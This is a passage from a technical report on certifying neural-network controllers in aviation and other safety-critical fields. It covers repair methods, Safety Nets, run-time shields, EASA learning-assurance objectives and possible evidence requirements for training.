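where $K$ is at least as large as any value of $|p(x)|$. On the faulty piece $g = 1$, so $h = p$. Where $g = 0$, both terms are zero and the network's output is unchanged. Fu and Li prove that if $g$ drops steeply enough, the patch never makes a compliant piece non-compliant.

They compared their method with Sotoudeh and Thakur's on one network from a simplified horizontal collision-avoidance system. The network's original accuracy was 97.9%. The property requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and the network violated it on 87 linear pieces. To look for side effects, they checked 79 pieces on which the network satisfied the mirror-image property.

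| Pieces repaired | Accuracy, Sotoudeh and Thakur | Correct pieces broken | Accuracy, Fu and Li | Correct pieces broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.6% | 4% | 98.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 8% | 98.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 83.8% | 8% | 98.1% | 0% |
| 87 | 85.6% | 0% | 97.8% | 0% |

Local patches were clearly better in this test, but they add an average of 66 weights per piece, so patching all 87 pieces adds about 5,700 weights to a network that had about 3,000. The guarantee also requires engineers to find every faulty piece first, since patching only the piece around a known counterexample can leave other faulty pieces unrepaired.

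*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that repair methods with proofs often do not scale to larger networks. Its alternative estimates how much each unit contributes to the errors, then searches for better weights for the units that contribute most. Accuracy typically falls by less than 2%, but the method provides no proof, so engineers still have to verify the repaired network.

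### When the fault lies many steps before the failure

A controller's mistake may become visible only when it is too late to correct. Suppose a car is 5 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 3 metres per step. At each step the controller either brakes, which lowers the speed by 1, or holds the speed, and then the car moves. If the controller holds, the car is 2 metres away at speed 3. Either action now causes a collision, because the car moves 2 metres even if it brakes, so forbidding the last action doesn't help. The controller has to brake one step earlier. If it then keeps braking, the car stops 2 metres from the obstacle.

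Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present a method called ReachECO that searches backwards for such faults. It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. The repair has five steps:

1. Calculate step by step which states the controlled system can reach.
2. If an action leads to an unsafe state, look for another action from which the system can continue safely.
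3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action that allows a safe continuation one step longer. Record any states from which failure is unavoidable, so that later searches can avoid them.
4. Combine all the required changes into one controller that stays close to the original. If two changes demand different actions in the same cell, go back further.
5. Repeat the forward calculation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

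Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns is safe for the number of steps checked, or forever if the set of reachable states stops growing. They also prove that the search always ends, though possibly without a repair. If the search tries every action and the solver does not time out, it finds a repair whenever one exists that the approximate reachability calculation can confirm. These guarantees assume that the equations of motion are correct.

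Their main test was a cruise controller that must not hit the car in front. The table gives averages over several training runs, except for the local patches, which they tried on one network. "Lost states" are states from which a collision is unavoidable.

| Method | Known in advance | Time | Actions changed | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | All lost states | 2 s | 8.2% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, same type of controller | All lost states | 25 s | 96.9% | Yes |
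| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | All lost states | 1,760 s | 47.8% | Yes |
| Fu and Li's patches, ReLU network | All lost states | 88 s | 1.2% | Not checked |
| ReachECO | Collisions only | 19 s | 12.6% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | Collisions only | 47 s | 41.4% | No |

Fine-tuning can produce a controller that is proven to comply, but it changes far more of the controller's behaviour than local patching does. Local patching changed the least partly because the network it was applied to was safer to begin with. The verifier could not handle the patched design. ReachECO also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

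In a docking task, the amount of repair depended heavily on the training run. One of three controllers needed no changes. Another needed changes in five cells, although it had never failed in simulation. The third, which had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs, needed changes in 3,309 cells, still less than 0.001% of its total. In a steering task, the original controller also passed 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The collision may have been a rare real failure or a result of loose bounds.

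All of these systems have few state variables. The backward search requires a lot of computation when a fault lies many steps before the failure, and a standard ReLU controller lacks the fixed cells that the method depends on.

### Repairing a safety proof after the surroundings change

A controller can also lose its proof of safety without any change to its weights, for example when a new obstacle appears. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, address this case. Their proofs use a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that is at most zero at every initial state and positive at every unsafe one. At every safe state $s$ it must also satisfy

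$$B\big(F(s, f(s))\big) \le \lambda B(s), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The states where $B$ is at most zero therefore form a safe set that the system never leaves, like the set $S$ described earlier.

Lv and colleagues keep the old certificate and controller everywhere except in a box around the new obstacle. There, they use a certificate from another region and recalculate only its last layer. The conditions on that layer are linear, so this is again a linear program. It imposes the conditions at a grid of states, with safety margins wide enough to cover the states in between. If the program has no solution, they also adjust the controller, and if that fails, they retrain the certificate and controller for the box only. Finally, they check that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system can enter or leave the box.

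In tests on four small control tasks with five new obstacles each, local repair always succeeded. Retraining everything, with a two-hour limit, succeeded only for the first obstacle in three of the tasks. In those three cases, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. Most later obstacles took between 10 and 90 seconds, but the hardest took 15 minutes because it needed local retraining. Average reward fell by 16.2% compared with the original controller. In two tasks, a box at 60% of the usual size left no workable repair, while larger boxes took much longer.

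### Safety Nets: storing every mistake

When engineers have a complete table of correct answers, they can leave the network's errors in place and store the correct outputs for the inputs it gets wrong in a smaller lookup table. This combination is called a Safety Net. For each new input, the system checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* introduced the idea in 2021 for horizontal collision avoidance. The method divided the space between grid points into boxes, and verifiers checked each one. A box passed if every advisory the network could give inside it matched the original table's advisory at one of the corners. Boxes that failed went into the exception table. The guarantee therefore covered continuous regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and no remaining time before loss of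 vertical separation. This reduced problem still had 304,000 boxes, and the slower verifiers needed about two days or more per network design. *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (2024) developed the approach into a general framework for small networks.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published the first systematic study of Safety Nets. They replaced formal verification with a simpler check, which was to run the network on every grid state and store the states with a wrong advisory. They compared 120 combinations of activation function, depth, width and output format. Each network trained five times, for up to 10,000 passes through the data, and stopped early after 1,000 passes without improvement. The final systems use the best runs:

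| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers and units per layer | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Grid states | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems give the required advisory in every grid state. They take less than 0.1 milliseconds per advisory on a desktop computer, and only one advisory is needed per second.

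#### Why poor training costs memory

If the networks get a share $c$ of the $N$ grid states right and each exception takes $b$ bytes, the total size is

$$M = M_{\mathrm{networks}} + b\,N\,(1-c)$$

Training affects only $c$. A network stuck at a poor minimum makes more mistakes and needs a larger exception table, but the combined system still gives the right advisory in every grid state. This holds even for an untrained network, although the exceptions would then include most of the original table.

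In the vertical system, each additional percentage point of wrong states adds about 99 MiB of memory. If the networks got more than about 5% of states wrong, the system would no longer fit in the 512 MB of a current flight management computer. Sub-optimal training could therefore make the system exceed its memory limit, though it would still meet the requirement on the advisories. Christensen and colleagues found that beyond 50 to 100 units per layer, extra width barely improved the typical result but made the five runs differ much more, so the choice of run matters more for wide networks.

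A more compact file format would help as much as better training. Each vertical exception takes about 280 bytes, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing each one in 17 bytes would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB.

#### How far the results carry

Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of the Safety Nets with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs. This makes the compression look greater than it is, because the Safety Nets reproduce much smaller tables. A plain list of the advisories for every grid state, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in both cases less than the Safety Net takes in its current format. The study is therefore better evidence for guaranteed agreement than for compression.

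The guarantee also covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory. The horizontal grid has angles 9 degrees apart and, beyond 40,000 feet, only two distances, 48,000 and 56,000 feet. The system therefore treats an intruder 51,000 feet away as if it were 48,000 feet away. Engineers would have to show separately that this rounding is safe.

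Finally, the method requires a domain small enough to enumerate. The horizontal system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. With the full range of speeds and distances, Christensen and colleagues estimate 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 now. If the networks still got 0.35% of them wrong and each exception took 13 bytes, 40 exception tables would need about 2.2 GB. The real figure could be higher, because the full system is more complicated to learn. A network that takes camera images as input has too many possible inputs to enumerate.

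### Monitors and fallback controllers

Without a complete table, engineers can add a run-time monitor that checks each proposed action and switches to a fallback controller when necessary. Researchers often call this arrangement a shield. In one version, which Kresse and colleagues attribute to Maderbacher and colleagues (2025), the main controller may act only within a certified set of recoverable states. If $R$ is that set and $u$ the fallback controller, the system's action in state $s$ is

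$$a(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } F(s, f(s)) \in R \\ u(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the car in the earlier example, the fallback is to brake at every step. From speed $v$, the car then travels $v(v-1)/2$ metres before it stops, so $R$ contains the states in which the obstacle is more than that distance away. When the obstacle is 5 metres away and the car's speed is 3, the network's output is to hold that speed. This would leave the car 2 metres from the obstacle when it needs 3 metres to stop, so the monitor makes the car brake.

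The system is safe if it starts in $R$, if $R$ contains no unsafe state, and if the fallback controller never leaves $R$. Every action then leads to a state in $R$, whatever the network outputs. These conditions do not involve the network's weights, so the argument does not depend on how well the network was trained.

The conditions can be difficult to meet, however. The monitor needs accurate measurements of the current state and a reliable prediction of the next one, with a margin for errors in both. It must also finish its calculation before the action is due. Finally, there must be a suitable fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a second avoidance logic that is itself shown to be safe.

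Perception networks are even harder to monitor. If a camera network misses a "No Entry" sign, a monitor that receives only the network's output has no basis for intervening. It needs independent information, such as the aircraft's position on an airport map. It also has to detect when conditions such as fog are outside the network's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work.

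Verification can reduce the range of inputs that a shield has to monitor. Corsi and colleagues' obstacle-avoiding networks all had some unsafe inputs. They use a verifier in advance to identify the regions where the shield has to be active, and the network can act without supervision elsewhere.

Frequent interventions take time and can reduce performance. Lv and colleagues compared their repair method with a shield over 200 runs of one task with three new obstacles. The shield intervened 1,354 times and took 573 seconds in total, while the repair took 96 seconds. The success rate was 97% with the shield and 100% with the repair. They consider shields better for obstacles that soon disappear and repair better for those that stay. A badly trained network makes interventions more frequent, and there is little reason to keep the network if the fallback controller has to act most of the time.

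## What do certification rules require of training?

Developers who follow certification guidance must plan training, record it and show that it is repeatable. The most detailed guidance, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has sixteen objectives for the learning process, and none of them requires a network close to the global minimum of its loss. The trained network has to meet limits that its developers set in advance. Most certification documents written specifically for neural networks are still guidance or drafts, so developers can't yet certify a network by following a finished set of rules.

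### Which aviation texts are binding?

Existing standards for aircraft systems and software apply to neural networks too, but they assume that developers start from written requirements rather than data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) calls these standards insufficient and reports that aviation has no certification process for AI-based systems.

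EASA has been working towards formal rules for machine learning in stages. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. A Level 1 system assists people, and a Level 2 system works with them and may act under their supervision. EASA describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but may use it in individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

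Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026 as a consultation draft, and EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which operate with little or no human intervention.

EASA began the rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, the rules will build on Issue 02, so its objectives are a reasonable guide to what the rules may require. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to specific fields of aviation. A September 2026 status paper by EASA (2026) listed NPA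 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 among the agency's recent work, but no second proposal.

Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, set up in 2019. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) presented the development process that was to form the core of the standard, then called AS6983 and now numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when the two bodies aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming in their August 2026 study of Safety Nets. EUROCAE also plans a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

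### What developers have to record

EASA's term for evidence that developers managed the data, training and trained model properly is learning assurance. Issue 02 divides it into objectives and "anticipated means of compliance", which are suggestions for meeting them. These objectives have the most bearing on sub-optimal training:

| Objective | What developers have to do | What it can reveal about training |
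|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set requirements for training, including the learning algorithm, loss, starting weights and expected performance | Whether the choices were reasonable |
| LM-04 and LM-14 | Give a limit on the gap between errors in development and in service, then check it on test data | Whether results will carry over to new inputs |
| LM-05 | Document the result of training | Whether the loss was still falling at the end |
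| LM-07-SL | Justify the complexity of the model and show that training is reproducible | Whether another run gives a similar result |
| LM-08 | Show that the trained network's errors stay within the planned limits | Whether too much error remains |
| LM-09 | Measure performance on test data | Whether average performance is good enough |
| LM-10 | Verify the trained network against its requirements | Whether the network complies |
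| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | How much the result depends on chance |

Under LM-02, developers must explain how the loss relates to the performance they need. This is useful for collision avoidance, where a network can approximate the table's scores well and still choose the wrong advisory. Developers who proposed ordinary squared error would have to explain why reducing it should lead to the right advisories.

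For LM-05, EASA suggests keeping the curves of the loss and other error measures during training. These curves show whether the loss was still falling when training ended, but a flat curve doesn't show that training reached a global minimum.

Developers must also document changes made after training, such as removing connections or storing the weights with fewer digits, and assess their effect on the network. Issue 02 rules out learning in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says NPA 2025-07 takes the same approach, with learning done offline and updates made through a controlled change process.

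### Does the guidance cover random starting weights?

Issue 02 addresses random starting weights twice. LM-02 requires developers to specify a strategy for choosing them. LM-11 requires developers to analyse the learning algorithm's stability, and its suggested means of compliance focuses on changes to the training data, such as replaced examples, added noise and labelling errors. EASA says developers may also consider random initialisation, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings. EASA therefore recognises the seed as a possible source of instability, but doesn't explicitly require developers to train with several seeds.

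The result of a stability analysis depends heavily on the metric. Le and Cao's digit classifiers were almost equally accurate but differed widely in certified robustness, so developers who measured only accuracy would conclude that training was very stable. EASA expects developers to choose the metrics for robustness and stability, set acceptable levels and document both. A reviewer looking for evidence of compliance should therefore check that the stability analysis uses a metric close to the specification.

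LM-07-SL concerns the reproducibility of training, which can mean two things. In the narrow sense, developers can repeat a run with the same seed, data, software and hardware and get the same weights. This confirms that their records are complete, but a seed that leads to a poor minimum will do so every time. In the broader sense, they can change the seed and get a network that behaves similarly. EASA probably means the broader sense, because it warns that an overly complex model can vary too much for training to be reproducible.

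In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) match some of the objectives to their counterparts in Proposed Issue 03. Algorithm stability and reproducibility now share an objective, SU-LM-05, and LM-07-SL also corresponds to S-LM-04. They take LM-11 to cover random initialisation. Their method derives a system's operating conditions from data without random training, and they argue that it therefore avoids instability from random initialisation.

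### How much error may remain?

LM-08 comes closest to a limit on the training loss. Developers have to show that the trained network's bias and variance stay within the levels they set under LM-02. In this objective, EASA measures bias as the mean error on the training data and variance as the spread of that error.

The limit doesn't depend on what better training could have achieved. A network can therefore meet the limit even if it is far from optimal, and a network too small for its task can fail to meet it even after perfect training.

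Developers usually select the model with the smallest error on validation data, a separate set of examples for comparing candidates. EASA explicitly accepts that they may instead choose a simpler model with a higher bias if it meets the performance requirements, because simpler models are easier to train and explain and may work better on new data. Although this concerns the choice of model rather than a failed training run, the same principle applies in both cases, that the network has to be good enough for its purpose but doesn't have to be the best available.

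Poor training can still be detected under LM-08, because EASA's suggested means of compliance includes analysing the training errors for systematic patterns. For example, the two-unit network that learned $|x|$ only for positive inputs makes all its errors on negative inputs, which would be obvious from a plot even if the average error were acceptable. Developers would then have to address the pattern, whether or not they knew that a spurious minimum had caused it.

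LM-10 addresses compliance most directly. EASA recommends tests based on the requirements, with an analysis to confirm that the tests cover every requirement. Such tests can cover every requirement without covering every input, so they don't prove that a property holds throughout its region.

Formal verification could provide that proof. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but when it wrote Issue 02 it considered them limited to local evaluations. That limit still largely applies to image classifiers, but not to small networks such as the collision-avoidance prototypes, for which proofs cover whole regions of inputs.

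If the trained network fails verification, developers can correct the data or the training settings and try again. EASA warns that retrying may invalidate the test data, so developers may need a new, independent set. The same problem arises when they use a sampled test to choose among many networks.

### Why generalisation bounds don't detect poor training

LM-04 asks for a "generalisation bound", which limits how much worse a network can perform in service than in development. Write $E_{\mathrm{in}}$ for the error on the training data and $E_{\mathrm{out}}$ for the expected error in service. Developers have to state a gap $\varepsilon$ and a small probability $\delta$ such that

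$$\Pr\big(|E_{\mathrm{out}} - E_{\mathrm{in}}| < \varepsilon\big) > 1 - \delta$$

The probability refers to the random choice of training data. EASA gives a classical bound as an example:

$$|E_{\mathrm{out}} - E_{\mathrm{in}}| < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit.

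For neural networks, this bound is usually too loose to be useful. A small collision-avoidance network has about 13,000 weights and 2.7 million training examples. If $d$ equals the number of weights, which probably underestimates $d$ for a deep network, and $\delta$ is 5%, the bound is 0.17, so the share of wrong advisories could be up to 17 percentage points higher in service than in training. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 1.6 billion examples.

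EASA acknowledges the problem and suggests bounds based on a large, separate test set instead. These bounds don't depend on the network's complexity, but they require enough test data to support the claimed failure rate.

A generalisation bound limits only the difference between the error in training and the error in service, so even a perfect bound wouldn't show that training went well. The network that learned half of $|x|$ has a loss of about 1/12 on both its training data and new inputs from the same range. Its generalisation gap is almost zero, although it gives the wrong answer for nearly every negative input. Developers therefore need LM-04 and LM-08 together. If the error in training is at most 2% and the gap is at most one percentage point, the error in service is at most 3%.

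### Safety Nets as a test of the objectives

Safety Nets store the correct outputs for every grid state that the networks get wrong, so developers can meet some objectives without training the networks well. Christensen and colleagues have matched Safety Nets to the objectives in Issue 02.

For LM-04, they replace the probability with their exhaustive check of the table. The error is zero both in development and on every permitted grid input, so the gap between the two errors is also zero.

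The same check supports LM-10. The table is the formal specification, so comparing every output with it verifies that the network gives the required advisory for every grid state. Christensen and colleagues also apply this argument to IMP-11, which requires similar verification after developers convert the trained network into the version that will run on the aircraft.

Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into S-LM-06, a bound calculated before verification, and SU-LM-14, a check of the trained network. A Safety Net satisfies the check but doesn't help with the bound, which remains too loose for large networks. SU-LM-11 repeats LM-10 almost word for word.

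Christensen and colleagues conclude that even the worst network they tested "remains certifiable", because the table corrects all its errors. For LM-10, this is a strong argument, since poor training increases the memory the system needs but leaves its advisories correct.

The argument is weaker for certification as a whole. The gap is zero only at grid points, and developers would still have to justify rounding real measurements to those points. LM-05, LM-07-SL and LM-11 also still apply to the networks. An exhaustive check of the finished system doesn't show that training is reproducible or that another seed would give a similar result, so developers would have to supply that evidence separately or persuade EASA that it isn't needed.

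Christensen and colleagues use the complete table for training, validation and testing, which also conflicts with EASA's data rules. DM-06 requires a separate set for each, and for safety-related applications EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the other two. Christensen and colleagues have good reason to reuse the table, because no grid state is unseen. EASA makes an exception for networks that imitate another model, allowing test data to come from that model, but it doesn't mention using the same data for training and testing. EASA would therefore have to accept the exhaustive check as an alternative.

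### Design assurance levels

How much evidence developers need depends on how severe a failure would be. Aviation standards define five design assurance levels. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, Level B for hazardous failures, Level C for major, Level D for minor, and Level E for those with no effect on safety. These levels are unrelated to EASA's Levels 1 to 3, which concern the human role. A system that only assists a pilot can still need a high design assurance level if a wrong answer could lead to an accident.

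Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional aviation standards up to Level C for selected applications. One of their examples is *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), in which Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues used neural networks to find and read airport signs. Their previous version met the Level D requirements. To reach Level C, they combined two different networks so that an error in one would not necessarily cause an error in the whole system.

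Using two networks reduces the risk from poor training only if they fail on different inputs. Suppose each network misreads 1% of signs and the system detects any disagreement. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one sign in 10,000. If both fail on the same snow-covered signs, they could still be wrong together on 1% of signs. Different designs and starting weights may prevent the networks from getting stuck in the same way during training, but they don't help if both training sets lack snow-covered signs.

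The study is good evidence that developers can build a compliance argument for a system of medium criticality. But it is a case study rather than an approved product, and its method doesn't automatically extend to Levels A and B. Christensen and colleagues consider conventional verification insufficient above Level C and call for methods designed for AI. Collision avoidance networks would probably need a level above C, because a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder.

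EASA told Halldale in an interview that NPA 2025-07 also initially restricts how critical an AI system may be. Issue 02 sets a stricter limit for unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels. Its guidance on unsupervised learning applies only to components at Level D or the equivalent in air traffic management. One reason is that generalisation bounds are harder to establish without labels.

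The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. It told Halldale that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. This is stricter than requiring repeatable training, because developers can reproduce a network exactly and prove its properties without being able to explain its individual weights.

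### Road vehicles, industrial plants and medical devices

The main specification for AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) lists it among the emerging standards for autonomous systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Manufacturers use ISO/PAS 8800 voluntarily unless a contract or regulation requires it.

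ISO/PAS 8800 supplements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed processor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system can't recognise a pedestrian in poor light. Sub-optimal training falls mainly under ISO 21448, because a badly trained network can make errors even when it runs exactly as its weights specify.

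IEC 61508 is the general standard for industrial safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries. Both become binding only through laws, regulators or contracts. They use four safety integrity levels. A function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail up to once in ten demands at Level 1 but must fail less than once in 10,000 at Level 4.

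A test error of 0.005% doesn't by itself qualify a network for Level 4, because the numerical limits in IEC 61508 mainly apply to random hardware failures. The standard controls software errors through the methods used to develop and check the software. This resembles the aviation approach and has the same difficulty with behaviour learned from examples. The 2010 edition contains little about AI, but it advises against using AI to correct faults at Levels 2 to 4.

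ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is meant to connect AI with these standards. It distinguishes components that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. A small trained network with a clear specification would probably need additional methods. Technical reports don't contain requirements, so developers can't claim compliance with this one as they can with IEC 61508.

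Medical devices are subject to binding law. In the European Union, manufacturers must comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which covers software as well as physical devices. In the United States, many devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although the FDA's guidance on how to obtain it isn't binding. Under an FDA procedure for planned changes, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes how it will retrain a model and test the result, and then make those changes without a new application each time. Retraining can alter a network's compliance even when its accuracy stays the same, so the tests in such a plan matter more than how closely the new training procedure resembles the old one.

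The EU AI Act applies across many industries and has been law since 1 August 2024, though its obligations take effect in stages. Its duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, governing the training data, keeping technical documentation and achieving an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The documentation must describe the training methods and what the system is designed to optimise, but the Act doesn't require proof that training found the optimum.

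Article 108 of the EU AI Act brings the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation law through the sector's own rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. Aircraft developers will therefore meet them mainly through EASA's specifications, which were still a proposal in September 2026.

Under the original EU AI Act, duties start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

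## What evidence about training could certifiers ask for?

Existing rules require developers to document training, but accept any network whose errors stay within the planned limits. Certifiers could reasonably ask for more or less than this. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) distinguishes process-based certification, in which developers show compliance by completing a prescribed development process, from property-based certification, in which they show that the product has prescribed properties. Most current standards are process-based, and in 2021 there was no consensus on which properties to require.

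### The case for judging only the finished network

*On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) contrasts how regulators assess baby walkers and pacemaker software. They measure the force that tips a baby walker over and have little interest in how the manufacturer runs its design reviews, but for a pacemaker they rely on generic standards for the software's development process. Wassyng and colleagues object that a good process gives only a statistical guarantee over all products, which is weak evidence about any particular one. The slides *5 Criteria for Credibility* give process arguments "minimal credibility" and recommend building the safety argument around the product.

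Formal verification strengthens this position. Wassyng and colleagues explain that certifiers turned to process partly because nobody can test software completely. But a proof covers every input in its region, and it is equally valid if training got stuck or an engineer typed in the weights by hand. An exhaustive check has the same advantage, which is why Christensen and colleagues can call even their worst network certifiable. The position fits best where the specification covers everything the component can do.

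Even advocates of evidence about the product want developers to follow some process. In the late 1980s, Canadian regulators required correctness proofs for the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear power station. The proofs filled more than twenty large binders. The regulators granted a licence but also demanded a redesign to make the software easier to maintain. The operator and the regulator agreed in advance on what evidence the operator would deliver for the redesign, and licensing went much more smoothly. The process helped because it produced evidence about the product that others could check.

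### The case for evidence about training

The opposing position is based on the inputs that no specified property covers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that locates a runway's corners in images taken during approach. It argues that tests on images held back from training cannot readily distinguish a network that has learned the runway's geometry from one that relies on coincidences in the data, such as the colouring of a particular image source. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) goes further, arguing that the specification itself must now include the data and the learning process.

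Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, put this position in mathematical terms. Evidence from development gives an assessor some initial confidence, which failure-free operation then increases. Suppose the permitted failure probability is $p$, and the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the true probability is no more than a smaller value $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the rest of the assessor's belief lies just above $p$. After $n$ independent demands without a failure, confidence that the network meets the limit is at least

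$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, reaching 95% takes about 5,700 demands if $\theta$ is 10%, 3,300 if it is 50%, and 1,700 if it is 80%. Good evidence from development could therefore replace some of the testing. But a value for $\theta$ is hard to justify, because even a well-kept training log does not translate directly into a percentage. Zhao and colleagues show how to obtain a value from a robustness proof, but describe the link from other development activities to the failure rate as an open challenge.

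Repeated training could supply some of this evidence. Engineers can repeat a training run to see how often it produces a compliant network, which a software company cannot do when writing a program. If ten runs out of ten comply, engineers can be 95% confident that the procedure succeeds at least 74% of the time. This gives a measured version of the statistical guarantee that Wassyng and colleagues criticise. However, the success rate covers only requirements that engineers know how to check.

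Certifiers could also ask for an analysis of the finished network's internals. Valentin and colleagues broke down a network's internal description of each image into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as "content" if it behaved the same way in images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and as "style" otherwise. The final layer placed almost all its weight on content. This is evidence about the finished network rather than its training, but it addresses the network's general behaviour, which training evidence would otherwise have to support. It could still mislead, because a false cue common to all four sources would count as content.

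### Where training evidence belongs in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides safety case templates for learned components, in which training and verification support separate claims. It applies the templates to a network that finds road signs.

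The training claim is that the development approach was appropriate and that the chosen network meets its safety requirements on internal test data. The main evidence for it is a log of what the developers chose and why. The verification claim is that the network also meets the requirements on inputs the developers never used. Independent tests and, where feasible, formal proofs support this claim. Developers must also argue that the test platform resembles the real one and that the proved properties capture the intended meaning of the requirements.

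Certifiers can most reliably use a training log to check that the verification results are valid. The log can reveal, for example, that developers used the verification images to choose among networks. It cannot establish a property of the network, as a proof can, or a failure rate, as independent tests can.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) divide the argument differently in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored study. They use three "Overarching Properties": the requirements capture what people want (intent), the implementation meets them (correctness), and nothing else in the implementation has unacceptable effects (innocuity). Conditions on training come under correctness. For innocuity, which covers unspecified behaviour, they assume that the network will sometimes give a wrong answer to a normal input. Instead of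 relying on good training, they require later components to catch errors that requirements on the network cannot prevent.

Combining both kinds of evidence is an old idea. In *Software Certification*, Kelly (2014) considered it sensible to draw on both standards and safety cases. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) used outputs of the development process as evidence in an argument about the collision-avoidance networks.

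### Six possible requirements

Some of these requirements come from published proposals. The others are this report's inferences from the experiments described earlier and were not proposed as certification rules in the original papers.

Certifiers could ask developers to declare the number of training runs in advance and report every result, including each run's score against the specification. This would show how much the outcome varies by chance, and how strict a sampled test must be to account for developers choosing among runs. The computation required is modest for small networks. Christensen and colleagues report 77 hours of training for their horizontal system and 269 for the vertical one, on a single workstation. Repeated training could be impractical for large vision models. Developers could also evade the rule by calling their early runs "preliminary", unless the training software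 logs every run automatically.

The request with the clearest support is for evidence that developers did not use the test data to choose among training runs. Paterson and colleagues reserve a verification set that is used only after the development team considers the model fit for release. Paul and colleagues also require separate data for development and qualification. Developers therefore have to collect more data, and may need a new set after a failure. Separate data can still be unrepresentative. In Paul and colleagues' example, the training and test images are separate, but all of them show the same simulated runway.

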